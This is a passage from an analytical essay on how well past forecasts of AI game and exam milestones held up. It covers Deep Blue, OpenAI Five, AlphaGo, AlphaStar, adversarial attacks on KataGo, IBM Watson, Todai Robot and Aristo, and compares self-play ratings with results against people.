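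The team also chose not to build the fastest machine it could. In 1995 it still planned to use up to 1,024 chips and reach an effective speed of a billion positions per second, but the machine that won in 1997 had 480 chips. C. J. Tan, the project's manager, told Horgan that IBM had a computer in the same building with four times as many processors, but using it for the 1996 match would have stopped all other research there. Hsu says that further software work could have made the 1997 machine two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead.

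From August 1988 to May 1997, the speed of the team's best machine doubled about every 13 months on average. At that pace, gaining the missing factor of five would have taken another two and a half years, until late 1999. Deep Blue could win without it because the forecast had 500 points to spare, and the errors used up only about 440. The team would not have needed so large a margin if its rule had been right, but the rule proved wrong. As with Waymo's launch, the forecast of the date was much more accurate than the forecast of the metric.

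In 1996 Horgan asked the team why the forecast had failed, but he gave the predicted rating as 3,200 instead of 3,400. Tan replied that "our project did take longer than expected". Campbell said that the team had never predicted 3,200, that many people had misread a graph in the article, and that the team had carefully worded the projection as conditional on present trends continuing.

Campbell's defence is fair for the predicted rating, which the article made conditional on the link between speed and strength. It is weaker for the predicted victory, because the article said the team believed that speed alone would be enough for "a serious challenge to the world champion" and that the other improvements would let the machine win. "Perhaps as soon as 1992" is also hard to score, since it gives an early possible date but no central estimate. Hsu had given a firmer date in a poll the year before.

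### What other forecasters expected

In a poll at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players estimated when a computer would defeat the world champion. Phelps and Whitley (1993) reported the answers in an online discussion, *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, taking them from a book by David Levy and Monty Newborn. Hsu said 1994, which was three years too early, and the median answer was about 2000, which was about three years too late. At least one person answered "never".

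| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Forecast date | Error against 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, extending a curve of program ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hsu, in the poll | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Median of the poll | 1989 | about 2000 | 3 years late |
| Mean of the poll, leaving out "never" | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
| Levy, in the poll | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Deep Thought team | 1990 | "perhaps as soon as 1992" | 5 years early, if read as a date |
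| Robert Hyatt, chess programmer | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years late |

The question did not distinguish between a single game and a match, though Hyatt, who took part, said he understood it to mean a match. The distinction made a large difference to some people's forecasts. One contributor to the 1993 discussion guessed 1996 for a game, which was correct, and 2020 for a match.

Winning a match also did not prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. Levy (1997) placed it among the world's top four, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* uses Swedish records to show that the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating in 2006. By that standard, the median answer was six years too early.

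Kasparov's forecasts were worse than the team's. In January 1988 he said there was "no way" a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen ten months later. When asked in a 1989 interview, quoted in *Chess and Computers*, whether a computer would one day be world champion, he answered "Ridiculous!" By 1990 he accepted that a machine searching a billion positions per second might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He reasoned that the best players could prepare for a machine's particular weaknesses. He did so successfully in 1996, but a year later he lost to a machine that searched only 200 million positions per second.

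Specialists who studied programs' weaknesses also tended to overestimate how long it would take to beat the champion. At a 1991 conference (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991, *IJCAI 1991 Panel*), the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer said that conventional methods would not beat the champion in a match for a long time. He argued that it was easy to set up positions that a program would not understand, even if it ran a thousand times faster. His colleague Tony Marsland expected the champion to lose a 12-game match within 25 years.

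Levy tried both approaches. In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?* (Levy, 1986), he extrapolated from the ratings of programs from 1967 to 1985 and arrived at 1994. When he answered the poll three years later, he gave a date two decades after that, which was much less accurate.

Hyatt had said 2000 in the poll, but by 1993 he too thought victory was further away. He had spent a couple of years on one problem, how a program should judge whether an isolated pawn with a clear path to promotion was a strength or a weakness, and its difficulty changed his mind. He also correctly doubted that Deep Blue could reach 14 plies, but it won with about 12.

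## Self-play ratings and matches in Dota 2, Go and StarCraft

Deep Blue's predecessor was rated on games against outside opponents, so its team could measure progress only as fast as it could arrange games. Developers of a program that learns by *self-play*, meaning games against copies of itself, can match each new version against old ones around the clock and plot a new rating every few hours. The resulting curve is detailed and easy to produce, but it only shows how much stronger the program is than its earlier versions.

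### Tying the scale to people

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains how OpenAI rated OpenAI Five, its program for the five-against-five game. OpenAI kept a pool of 83 frozen programs, mostly earlier versions, and estimated their strengths with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. A program that plays at random rates 0, a hand-written program that can beat beginners but not amateurs rates about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions rates 254. OpenAI rated each new version from 750 games against pool members rated within 10 points of it, and got a new rating about every two hours.

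A gap of 8.3 points means that the stronger program wins about 80% of games, and a gap of 10 means about 85%. Both figures fit the formula

*p* = Φ(*d* / 9.9)

where *p* is the probability of winning, *d* is the rating gap and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A lead of two points, for example, gives a 58% chance of winning. OpenAI found that early training runs with identical settings could differ by about that much, so a change of two points may be noise.

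No human takes part in this procedure. To predict when the program will beat a particular person, the team has to convert its self-play rating, *s*, into strength against people, *h*. In the simplest case the two are related by a straight line:

*h* = *a* + *c* · *s*

The constant *a* sets where the program stands among human players, and *c* is the number of points it gains against people for each point gained against itself. One match against humans cannot determine both, so the team needs matches at two or more stages of training. If the self-play rating rises by *g* points a month and the program is *H* points short of its human target, it will reach the target in *H*/(*c* · *g*) months. A team that assumes *c* is 1 when it is 0.5 will expect to win in half the time it needs.

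*c* is probably below 1, because a new version can raise its self-play rating by learning to punish a mistake that only its predecessors make, which doesn't help it against people. *c* can also change during a project, when the rules change or people find a new way to play against the program.

### The one-against-one program of 2017

The self-play rating of OpenAI's one-on-one Dota 2 program rose in a nearly straight line, which means that each version would beat the version from a week earlier by about the same margin. OpenAI also tested the program against people and reported their strength using Dota's matchmaking rating. About 15% of players have a rating below 1,500, 58% below 3,000 and 99.99% below 7,500.

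| Date in 2017 | Human opponent | Matchmaking rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Tester | 1,500 | Tester says he is improving faster than the program |
| Early June | Same tester | 1,500 | Program wins |
| 30 June | Tester | 3,000 | Program wins most games |
| 8 July | Semi-professional tester | 7,500 | Program barely gets its first win |
| 7 August | Blitz, Pajkatt and CC&C, current or former professionals | 6,200 to 8,900 | Program wins 3–0, 2–1 and 3–0 |
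| 9 August | Arteezy, a top professional | 10,000 | Program wins 10–0 |
| 10 August | Sumail, a top one-against-one player | 8,300 | Program wins 6–0 |
| 11 August | Dendi, a former world champion | 7,300 | Program wins 2–0 |

The program's results against humans did not improve at a steady rate. Between early June and 30 June it climbed about 1,500 points on the human scale. At that pace it would have reached 10,000 around the end of October, but it beat Arteezy on 9 August. Most of this faster progress came in the eight days after 30 June, when the program went from winning most games against a 3,000-rated tester to winning one game against a tester rated 7,500. The comparison is rough, because winning most games is a stricter test than winning one and matchmaking ratings come mainly from the team game. Still, a forecaster using the self-play line and the first two human results would have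 predicted a date almost three months too late.

Expert opinion predicted results no better. The three players who lost on 7 August all agreed that Sumail would work out how to beat the program, and Arteezy said Sumail could. Sumail won two of three games against the 9 August version but lost all six against the next day's version, which had gained just two rating points. Nine games is a small sample, but the result reversed after a gain that barely shows on the self-play curve.

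The self-play rating also missed weaknesses that the program's earlier versions never exploited. Pajkatt won his one game by buying an item unusually early, and OpenAI then added that purchase to the program's training. Players at the public event found three kinds of trick, the simplest of which was to lure the computer-controlled soldiers into chasing the player around the map while the program's tower slowly fell. OpenAI thought it could fix such problems one by one in this version of the game, but expected the five-against-five game to require a program that could handle unfamiliar situations.

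### OpenAI Five and the August deadline

OpenAI Five also improved quickly against people. According to OpenAI, the version of 15 May 2018 won one of two games against a team of OpenAI employees of about average skill. The version of 6 June won every game against them and two stronger teams. OpenAI then arranged informal games against an amateur team and a semi-professional team, "expecting to lose soundly", but OpenAI Five won two of the first three games against each. Later that month, OpenAI announced that it aimed to beat top professionals in August.

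On 5 August, OpenAI Five played a public match, the Benchmark, against a team in the top 0.05% of players. Four of the team's five members had played professionally. OpenAI (2018) reported the program's estimate of its chance of winning each game, made once both sides had their characters, or "heroes". The estimate was 95% in the first game and 76.2% in the second, and the program won both. In the third, the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for the program. Its estimate was 2.9%, and it lost.

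These forecasts were good, with an average squared error of 0.02, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%. But the program had learned to make them from games between versions of itself, so they mainly measured which side had the better heroes. Human observers thought the heroes in the first game were about even. A forecast based on self-play can't take much account of the human team's skill, which was the main uncertainty about the professionals.

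Four days after the Benchmark, OpenAI Five played a private series against Team Secret, one of the best professional teams, and lost 2–1. The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018) quotes OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman as saying publicly that the program had been "crushed" and had also lost to several non-professional teams the following week. Before the matches at The International, the game's annual world championship, OpenAI staff put the chance of winning below 50% in an internal poll. The blogger gwern quotes Brockman's account of the poll and his more hopeful rule of thumb that OpenAI usually began playing a team when the program was about as good as the team, and that the program overtook the team within a week or two.

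The poll was right. On 22 and 23 August, OpenAI Five lost to paiN Gaming, one of the top 18 teams in the world, and then to a team of Chinese stars. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) lists the differences from the Benchmark: the opponents were much better, a third party chose the heroes, and each hero no longer had an invulnerable courier to deliver items. The program had developed an aggressive style that relied on those couriers, and it had trained for only six days with the normal single courier, which opponents could kill.

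OpenAI did not blame the courier rule for the losses. The program's earlier loss to Team Secret supports that view, because it came under the old rule, with heroes the program had chosen itself. But the rule may have made the later games harder. OpenAI said the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games, though this is hard to check. Brockman admitted the program's estimates of its own chances had become unreliable, probably because OpenAI had stopped training that part of the network.

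With further training, the program beat professional teams. On 5 October it won all three games of a private series against Team Lithium, two of them with the heroes from The International. It then won all nine of its listed games against three more professional teams, including both games against the world champions, OG, in April 2019. OpenAI was about six weeks late if the target was a series win over any professional team, or almost eight months late if it was a public win over a top team. Outsiders could not have used the earlier date at the time, because OpenAI did not announce the private wins until April.

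### Rating against computing power

OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement after The International to eight times as much training computation. In tests, the April version beat the August version 99.9% of the time. By the formula above, that is a lead of about 31 points, or roughly 10 points for each of the three doublings in computation. A forecaster could use this rate to estimate how much computation the next gain will require.

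But the estimate would be biased, because the two versions played under the April rules, and only the newer one had trained on them. The same problem distorts OpenAI's whole curve of rating against computing power. The curve bends upward at about 600 petaflop/s-days, of about 770 in total. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a computer that does 10¹⁵ operations per second.) OpenAI thinks the bend is partly due to a major game update at that point and a new action it gave the program. Earlier versions had trained without either, which lowered their scores. Anyone who attributed the bend to faster learning would have forecast too much progress.

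The amount of computing needed to reach a given rating also varied. In May 2019 OpenAI trained a new program from scratch, using the final rules and the final version of its training code. Training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original total, and the new program won more than 98% of its games against the one that had beaten OG. The original run used more computing because it also had to adapt to more than 20 changes in the program and the game. Its curve would therefore have been a poor guide to how much computing a second project needed.

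One of OpenAI's own extrapolations also failed. Training had hardly slowed when OpenAI went from 5 heroes to 18, so it expected to add more just as easily. After several weeks of training with up to 25 heroes, the program played the new ones at about the level of the top 5% of players. It was still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG. OpenAI went back to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and did not establish why progress had slowed.

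### How the staff's judgement compared

The self-play curve correctly indicated the direction of progress and, broadly, its speed. After the losses in August, Brockman noted that the learning curves had not flattened, and the program beat professionals within two months. But the curve did not show how professional teams would rate on the same scale, or how well the program would play with a new rule or 25 heroes.

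OpenAI's staff, who had both the curve and the program's results against people, were too pessimistic about its chances against the semi-professional team in June but right about the professionals in August. The August poll deserves only modest credit, because Team Secret had beaten the program less than two weeks earlier. Brockman based his one-to-two-week rule on several earlier teams that the program had overtaken, but the rule was too optimistic this time.

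Outsiders' forecasts were reasonably accurate. After the August losses, gwern gave "decent odds" that the program would win at the next International. The AI researcher Irpan argued in April 2019 that moving from semi-professional to professional level was mostly a matter of training time and steady improvement. Irpan also expected the public to find tricks that beat the program, as people had with the one-against-one version.

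| Forecaster | Date | Expectation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals who had lost to the one-against-one program | August 2017 | Sumail would find a way to beat it | He beat one version and lost 6–0 to the next |
| OpenAI staff | June 2018 | Clear losses to amateur and semi-professional teams | Two wins in the first three games against each |
| OpenAI's announcement | June 2018 | Aim to beat top professionals in August | Missed by six weeks to eight months, depending on the event |
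| OpenAI staff poll | August 2018 | Less than 50% chance of winning | Two losses |
| gwern | August 2018 | "Decent odds" of winning by the next International | Beat the reigning champions four months before it |
| Irpan | April 2019 | The public would find tricks that worked | 42 public wins in 7,257 games |

The public games are hard to interpret. OpenAI Five won 7,215 and lost 42, but opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Without those games, its win rate falls only from 99.4% to 99.0%. Brockman said that nobody had found an easy trick of the kind that defeats hand-written programs (Clayton, in *Over 99 per cent of players couldn't beat OpenAI's Dota 2 bot*), but an average over thousands of teams is weak evidence of how the program would do against a strong team that had studied it. N0tail, one of the OG players, thought his team would win at least one of five further games, and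 would win "very reliably" if it could play 50. OpenAI retired the program from competition, so nobody tested his forecast.

### AlphaGo and the slow trend before it

In Go, the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, which provided a simple way to measure programs against people. In 2012 the program Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, who held the highest professional rank, with handicaps of five and four stones. A year later the program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a champion of the 1970s, with a handicap of four. At that rate, an even game still seemed a long way off. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that a win without a handicap might take ten years, though he said he didn't like making predictions.

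About a year and a half later, in October 2015, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 without a handicap. A chart by DeepMind (2017) puts Crazy Stone at an Elo rating of about 1,900 and the AlphaGo that beat Fan at about 3,100. Coulom's estimate failed because AlphaGo used a different method, which combined search with deep neural networks, and he could not have predicted from earlier programs' results how well it would work.

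AlphaGo next played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016 and won 4–1. Before the match, the only public evidence of its strength was its match against Fan, a much weaker professional. In DeepMind's own tests, the version that played Lee won more than half its games against the version that had beaten Fan, even after giving it a handicap of three or four stones. If the team had this result before the match, it had good reason to expect a comfortable win, provided that the improvement carried over to human opponents.

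Only part of the improvement carried over. In a 2016 chart, DeepMind rated the version that played Lee above 4,000 and warned that the ratings came from self-play. By 2017 it had lowered that rating to about 3,700 after adding the results against Fan and Lee to the calculation, because self-play alone made AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high. The gain between the two matches therefore shrank from at least 900 points to about 600, which makes *c* two-thirds at most. The 3,700 rating can't count as a forecast of the Lee match because it already includes the result.

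Even this correction is imprecise. A 4–1 score implies a lead of about 240 points, but a program 500 points ahead would still lose at least one of five games about a quarter of the time.

Handicaps between programs are just as misleading. According to Okun's *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient* (2017), David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, said that the version that beat Fan could give four stones to the best earlier programs. Those programs had needed four stones against Ishida, which would make that version about his equal. That version's successor could give it three or four stones, and so should have been able to give a professional like Ishida as many. Lee was certainly stronger than Ishida was by then, but later results also suggest that this calculation overstates the successor's strength. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played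 three games against KataGo, an open-source program that is almost certainly much stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016. With a head start of two stones, worth about 17 points, he lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points (羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026)). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported that he then won the series.

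### AlphaStar and the camera

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player commands an army in real time. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, in private matches, 5–0 each. DeepMind showed those games in January 2019 and then had a new version play MaNa live, and MaNa won.

In the private games, AlphaStar could see everything visible to its side across the whole map at once, but in the live game it had to move a camera around the map, as people do. On DeepMind's internal ranking, versions with the camera were almost as strong as those without it, and both were rated above 7,000, a professional level. But the version that played MaNa in the live game was a prototype with only seven days of training.

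The new camera interface, the short training and MaNa's experience could each explain the loss, and one game is not enough to separate their effects. MaNa had already played five games against AlphaStar, and he found that he could repeatedly draw its army back to its base by attacking there with a few units. The internal ranking could not have shown beforehand which factor mattered, because it was based on games between versions of AlphaStar, none of which played like MaNa. OpenAI noted that both OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had beaten good professionals in private before losing their live matches.

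DeepMind's next test was much more informative because AlphaStar played many different people and earned a rating on the human scale, so DeepMind did not need to convert a self-play rating. Later in 2019, DeepMind entered AlphaStar in StarCraft II's public online rankings, with the camera and stricter limits on its speed. AlphaStar played anonymously and finished above 99.8% of active players.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to amateurs' victims

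*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo, at a time when Go programs were so far ahead of people that the remaining risk seemed small. This *adversary* learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's neural network to predict its moves. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, after training with less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

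The adversary plays Go so badly that even amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. Searching longer helps only partly, since the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The strategy also works on other strong Go programs, and human experts can learn to use it without a computer's help.

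No single rating can describe these results, because ratings only work if strength is *transitive*, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Under the Elo formula, a 97% score puts the adversary about 600 points above KataGo. KataGo is far above any amateur, so the adversary should be even further above them, but it loses to them. Self-play had not exposed the problem because KataGo usually played against itself, and it did not play the way the adversary does.

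KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the retrained program never lost to the original adversary. After more training, however, that adversary won 92% of games with a slight variation of the same attack. They also put a program through nine rounds of attack and defence. It learned to beat nearly every adversary it had trained against, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the program, won 81% of games against it. Using a different type of neural network from KataGo's did not solve the problem either.

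These experiments show how a project's own measure of robustness can mislead. A team that tracked losses to known attacks would have seen the rate fall to zero and might have declared the weakness fixed, but the relevant rate, against newly trained attackers, remained high. Even KataGo's strongest network from May 2024, which had trained on more of these attacks, lost 56% of games to a new adversary while examining 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only opponents as strong as itself may settle on a way of judging positions that fails badly elsewhere.

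Professionals think the weakness still hasn't been fixed. In August 2026 Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing chaotic, apparently stupid moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026)). He made the claim in a livestream, without a controlled test, but it fits the published experiments. A month earlier, Shin had needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo in ordinary play.

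## Question-answering projects: Watson, Todai Robot and Aristo

Developers can measure a question-answering program without an opponent by giving it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right. IBM also plotted the results of Watson, its program for the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, on the same chart as those of past human winners.

In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants see a clue, and the first to press a buzzer after the host has read it may answer. A correct answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so contestants need to judge how likely they are to be right. An IBM team led by David Ferrucci started work on Watson in 2007. In January 2011 Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's two most successful players, in a match broadcast the following month.

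### The chart and its target

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains how the chart works. Watson gives each answer a confidence score and attempts a clue only if the score is above a threshold. *Precision* is the share of attempted clues that it gets right. Lowering the threshold makes Watson attempt more clues, usually with lower precision, and plotting precision at every threshold gives a curve.

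The curve therefore measures both how many clues a system can answer correctly and how well it separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A system that gets 40% of all clues right could get 80% right on the best half if it separated them perfectly. With no ability to separate them, its precision would stay at 40% however few clues it attempted.

To set the human standard, the team analysed nearly 2,000 past games and plotted each winner's precision against the share of clues they answered. Most winners fell in what the team called the "winners cloud", centred on 40% to 50% of clues answered with 85% to 95% precision. Jennings answered an average of 62% of clues with 92% precision during his 74-game winning streak in 2004.

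| Date | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2006 | PIQUANT, IBM's earlier system, as a baseline | 47% precision on the 5% of clues it was most confident about, 13% on all clues |
| Mid-2008 | Watson | More than 50% on all clues |
| December 2008 | Watson | About 70% precision on 70% of clues |
| Spring 2010 | Watson | About 85% precision on 70% of clues |
| Completed system | Watson | 71.1% on all clues |

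The last figure comes from *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013), which reports a test of the full system on 3,508 new clues. The chart that Ferrucci (2010) showed in talks also has curves for December 2007, May and August 2008, May and October 2009, and November 2010.

The team measured this metric unusually well. The developers never looked at the test clues, so they could not tune Watson to them, and a test of a few thousand clues was enough to detect a change of about half a percentage point.

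Even so, a forecast would have depended heavily on the choice of scale. The baseline got 13% of all clues right, so its precision on any 70% of them was at most 19%. By December 2008, Watson's precision on 70% of clues was 70%, a gain of at least 51 points in two years. A straight line through those two results reaches 85% in mid-2009, but Watson got there around April 2010. Projecting the share of wrong answers would have worked much better. That share fell from between 81% and 87% to 30% in 24 months, halving about every 16 months. At that rate it would have reached 15% in April 2010, about when it did.

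This is only one successful check, based on rounded figures, and nobody on the team is known to have made such a forecast. But the result fits Ferrucci's description of the work. He told Clive Thompson that a new algorithm had at first improved performance by 10% or 15%, but by 2010 half a percent was a good improvement (Thompson, 2010, *What Is I.B.M.'s Watson?*). Progress in percentage points slowed because fewer errors remained, and those were the hardest to fix.

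Early progress was also less smooth than it appears from these figures. The team spent many months trying to adapt PIQUANT and published methods, with little effect. It did not adopt the design that worked until late 2007. That design combined more than 100 techniques and learned how much weight to give each. Anyone extrapolating from the results of the first half of that year would have expected the project to fail.

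### Speed, the buzzer and betting

The chart measured human winners and Watson slightly differently. A winner's dot showed the share of clues the player answered after beating two rivals to the buzzer, while Watson's curve showed the share it would attempt with no rivals. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) estimated that strong champions tried to buzz on 80% of clues and the ten best players on about 86%. A version of Watson whose curve only just touched the cloud of winners' dots was therefore weaker than those players. The team allowed for this by aiming to answer about 70% of clues, well beyond the centre of the cloud, with more than 80% precision.

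IBM also wanted Watson to answer within three seconds, but the chart did not show speed. When Watson reached 70% precision in late 2008, it took about two hours to answer one clue on a single processor. IBM eventually divided the work among 2,880 processor cores, which would cut two hours to 2.5 seconds if the work were divided perfectly.

An average over many years of old clues would also have overstated how well Watson would do in a current episode. Ferrucci (2013) called the game "a moving target". A team member sorted the clues by date and found that Watson did worse on those written after 2002, when the show's writers had made them more playful.

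IBM measured the rest by staging real games, which the team called sparring matches. It built a replica of the studio, hired a host, and used episodes the show had recorded but not yet broadcast. Between October 2009 and March 2010, Watson played 73 games against former contestants, none of whom had appeared on more than three episodes, and won 47 of them, or 64%. In the autumn of 2010, it played 55 games against stronger opponents, who had reached the semi-finals or final of the show's annual Tournament of Champions, and won 39, or 71%.

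These games exposed weaknesses that the chart could not show. Thompson watched more than 20 of them and found that people often beat Watson to the buzzer. The host usually took six or seven seconds to read a clue, but very short clues could leave Watson too little time to finish its calculations. People could also buzz before they had worked out the answer, because the rules gave them five more seconds to reply. In McKinsey's *Changing the game*, a contestant who won all three of his games against Watson says that the show deliberately supplied weaker opponents at first. If so, the early win rate was a poor guide to how Watson would do against champions, though the second series largely corrected this.

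### From precision to a chance of winning

The team also built a simulator that converted Watson's test results into a probability of winning. For each clue, it drew at random which players tried to buzz, who won the buzzer and whether that player was right, without processing any language. The probabilities for human players came from about 3,000 past episodes, and Watson's came from its test results and practice games. For example, the team estimated that Watson would beat two champions to the buzzer 73% of the time when all three tried to buzz.

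Before the second series of sparring games, the simulator predicted that Watson would win 72.4% of them, with an average score of $24,950. Watson won 70.9%, with an average score of $23,900. The simulator was less accurate about how often Watson would be ahead before the last clue, predicting 81% when the actual figure was 89%. The team refitted the simulator after the games, but its predictions were no better overall.

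With only 55 games, chance would typically move the win rate by about six points, so the close agreement was partly luck. But IBM had forecast performance against people in advance, which OpenAI and DeepMind could not do from self-play ratings alone. IBM could do this because there was a detailed record of human play on *Jeopardy!* and a clue's difficulty did not depend on who was playing. Human opponents could study Watson's weaknesses, but they could not choose the clues.

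The televised match was weaker evidence than the sparring games because it had only two games. Watson finished with $77,147, ahead of Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. Despite the large final margin, the team feared during the second game that Jennings would find the last *Daily Double*, a hidden clue that lets a player bet heavily, but Watson found it first. IBM and the producers had also agreed to leave out clues with pictures or sound and those that needed spoken instructions, so Watson faced a somewhat narrower range of clues than human contestants normally do.

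### Who chose the date

Ferrucci's group made the first forecast in late 2006, before there was a performance curve to extrapolate. It concluded that a computer could reach the goal in three to five years, based on recent progress in automated reasoning, the available computing power and the growing supply of usable data. Watson won about four years later, so the forecast was accurate, although its two-year range was fairly wide.

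The curve then influenced when IBM approached the show. According to Thompson, Watson had edged into the winners cloud by 2008, and IBM's executives were confident enough that it could compete to call the producer, Harry Friedman. After that, the timing also depended on television schedules. McKinsey's *The programmer's dilemma* says that Friedman had to see a workable machine by 2009 if he was to approve a match for late 2010 or early 2011. According to Scientific American's *IBM readies supercomputer to face off against Jeopardy! contestants*, IBM hoped in April 2009 to hold the final in 2010. The match took place two weeks into 2011.

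According to an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the people in charge looked at the 2010 results, decided Watson was ready and then scheduled the games. This fits the earlier plans if IBM used the chart to confirm a rough date rather than to calculate one. None of the team's accounts describes anyone extending the curve to a particular month. In June 2010 Thompson thought Watson would still lose to Jennings unless it improved, so IBM was relying on further progress when it planned a match for as early as that autumn.

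### Watson in medicine

IBM wanted to sell the technology, and in 2010 its head of research, John Kelly, told Thompson that he wanted to create "a Watson M.D." In 2008 the team had tested how well Watson's ability carried over to other questions by giving it simpler factual questions from a government-run competition. Watson got about 35% right, although it was scoring above 50% on *Jeopardy!* clues. The team then spent a few weeks adapting Watson, which included adding components built for the competition and retraining it on the competition's questions, and the score rose above 60%.

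So the *Jeopardy!* curve was a poor guide to performance even on another quiz, but the team could close the gap quickly when it had plenty of questions with agreed answers. Medicine offered far fewer of these. In 2010 the team ran the unchanged system on 188 diagnosis questions from a doctors' quiz, which was still much more like *Jeopardy!* than hospital work is. *Watson* (2013), a paper on adapting the system to health care, described a program that would weigh evidence for many possible diagnoses and identify missing information. The *Jeopardy!* curve did not measure how well Watson read patient records or whether its advice helped anyone.

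MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas, began working with IBM in 2012 on a system to recommend treatments. It shelved the project in 2016 without putting the system into routine clinical use. University of Texas auditors, who put the cost at about $62 million, examined contracts and spending, not the quality of the software, so their report does not show that Watson's advice was bad. During the project, the hospital also switched to a new electronic records system that did not work with the software, a problem that a quiz score could not have predicted.

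Watson for Oncology, a separate product, was trained by doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. Its main public metric was how often its treatment recommendations matched those of other doctors. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) reported 93% agreement for 638 breast cancer patients in Bengaluru, India, whereas Lee and colleagues (2018) found 49% for 656 colon cancer patients in South Korea. The cancers, local guidelines and insurance coverage all differed, so the lower figure does not mean that Watson was wrong half the time.

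Agreement with doctors was a weak proxy in any case, because a program that always agrees with them gives them no new advice, and only patients' results could show whether one that disagrees is better or worse than they are. In July 2018 the health news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations and training that relied on hypothetical patients. IBM spent about $4 billion building its health business and sold it for about $1 billion in 2022, according to the encyclopedia entry *IBM Watson*.

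### Todai Robot's plateau

Japan's National Institute of Informatics started the Todai Robot project in 2011, under the mathematician Noriko Arai. The goal was to pass the entrance exam of the University of Tokyo, known as Todai, by 2021. Like Watson's team, Arai's had a fixed target and a metric that closely matched it. Every year, the team entered its programs in mock exams that Japanese cram schools run for hundreds of thousands of students. The programs received a *deviation score*, on which the average student gets 50 and each 10 points is one standard deviation.

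| Year | Marks in the mock national exam | Deviation score |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 387 of 900 | 45.0 |
| 2014 | 386 of 900 | 47.3 |
| 2015 | 511 of 950 | 57.8 |
| 2016 | 525 of 950 | 57.1 |

Extending the 2013 to 2015 trend in a straight line would have predicted a deviation score of about 64 in 2016 and 70 in 2017, which is roughly the top 2% of students. Instead, the score fell slightly to 57 in 2016, even though the programs earned more marks. That was high enough for many Japanese universities but far below Todai's standard.

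The average hid large differences between subjects. In 2016 the mathematics program scored 76.2 on a mock version of Todai's own written exam, which put it in about the top 1%, while English remained close to the average. The team used different methods for each subject, and mathematics problems were easier to translate into a form a computer could solve. One curve for the whole exam therefore combined nearly finished subjects with others for which the team had no promising method.

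In November 2016 the team gave up trying to pass the exam because Arai thought the programs matched patterns and searched text without understanding its meaning, so more data and computing power would not fix their failures in reading. She then studied the reading skills of schoolchildren and found that many had similar trouble understanding what they read.

Arai's forecast was right about the project's methods but wrong about how long the obstacle would last. In 2019 a system from the telecommunications company NTT scored 185 out of 200 on that year's national English exam, a deviation score of 64.1. It used XLNet, a language model from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, and some of the researchers behind it had worked on the English part of the project. In 2025 the Japanese company LifePrompt gave Todai's exam to o1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and had a cram school mark the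 answers. The model scored above the pass mark for the medical track, the hardest to enter. That was four years after the project's deadline, so Arai's team was probably right that the project's system would not pass by 2021.

### Aristo's jump

The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle tested its program Aristo on science questions from the New York Regents exams, leaving out those that contained diagrams or required a written answer. In 2016 Clark, Etzioni and colleagues reported a score of 71.3% on the exam for fourth-graders, who are about nine years old. Eighth-grade questions were harder, and the best program in a public contest that the institute ran that winter, with hundreds of teams, got 59.3% of them right.

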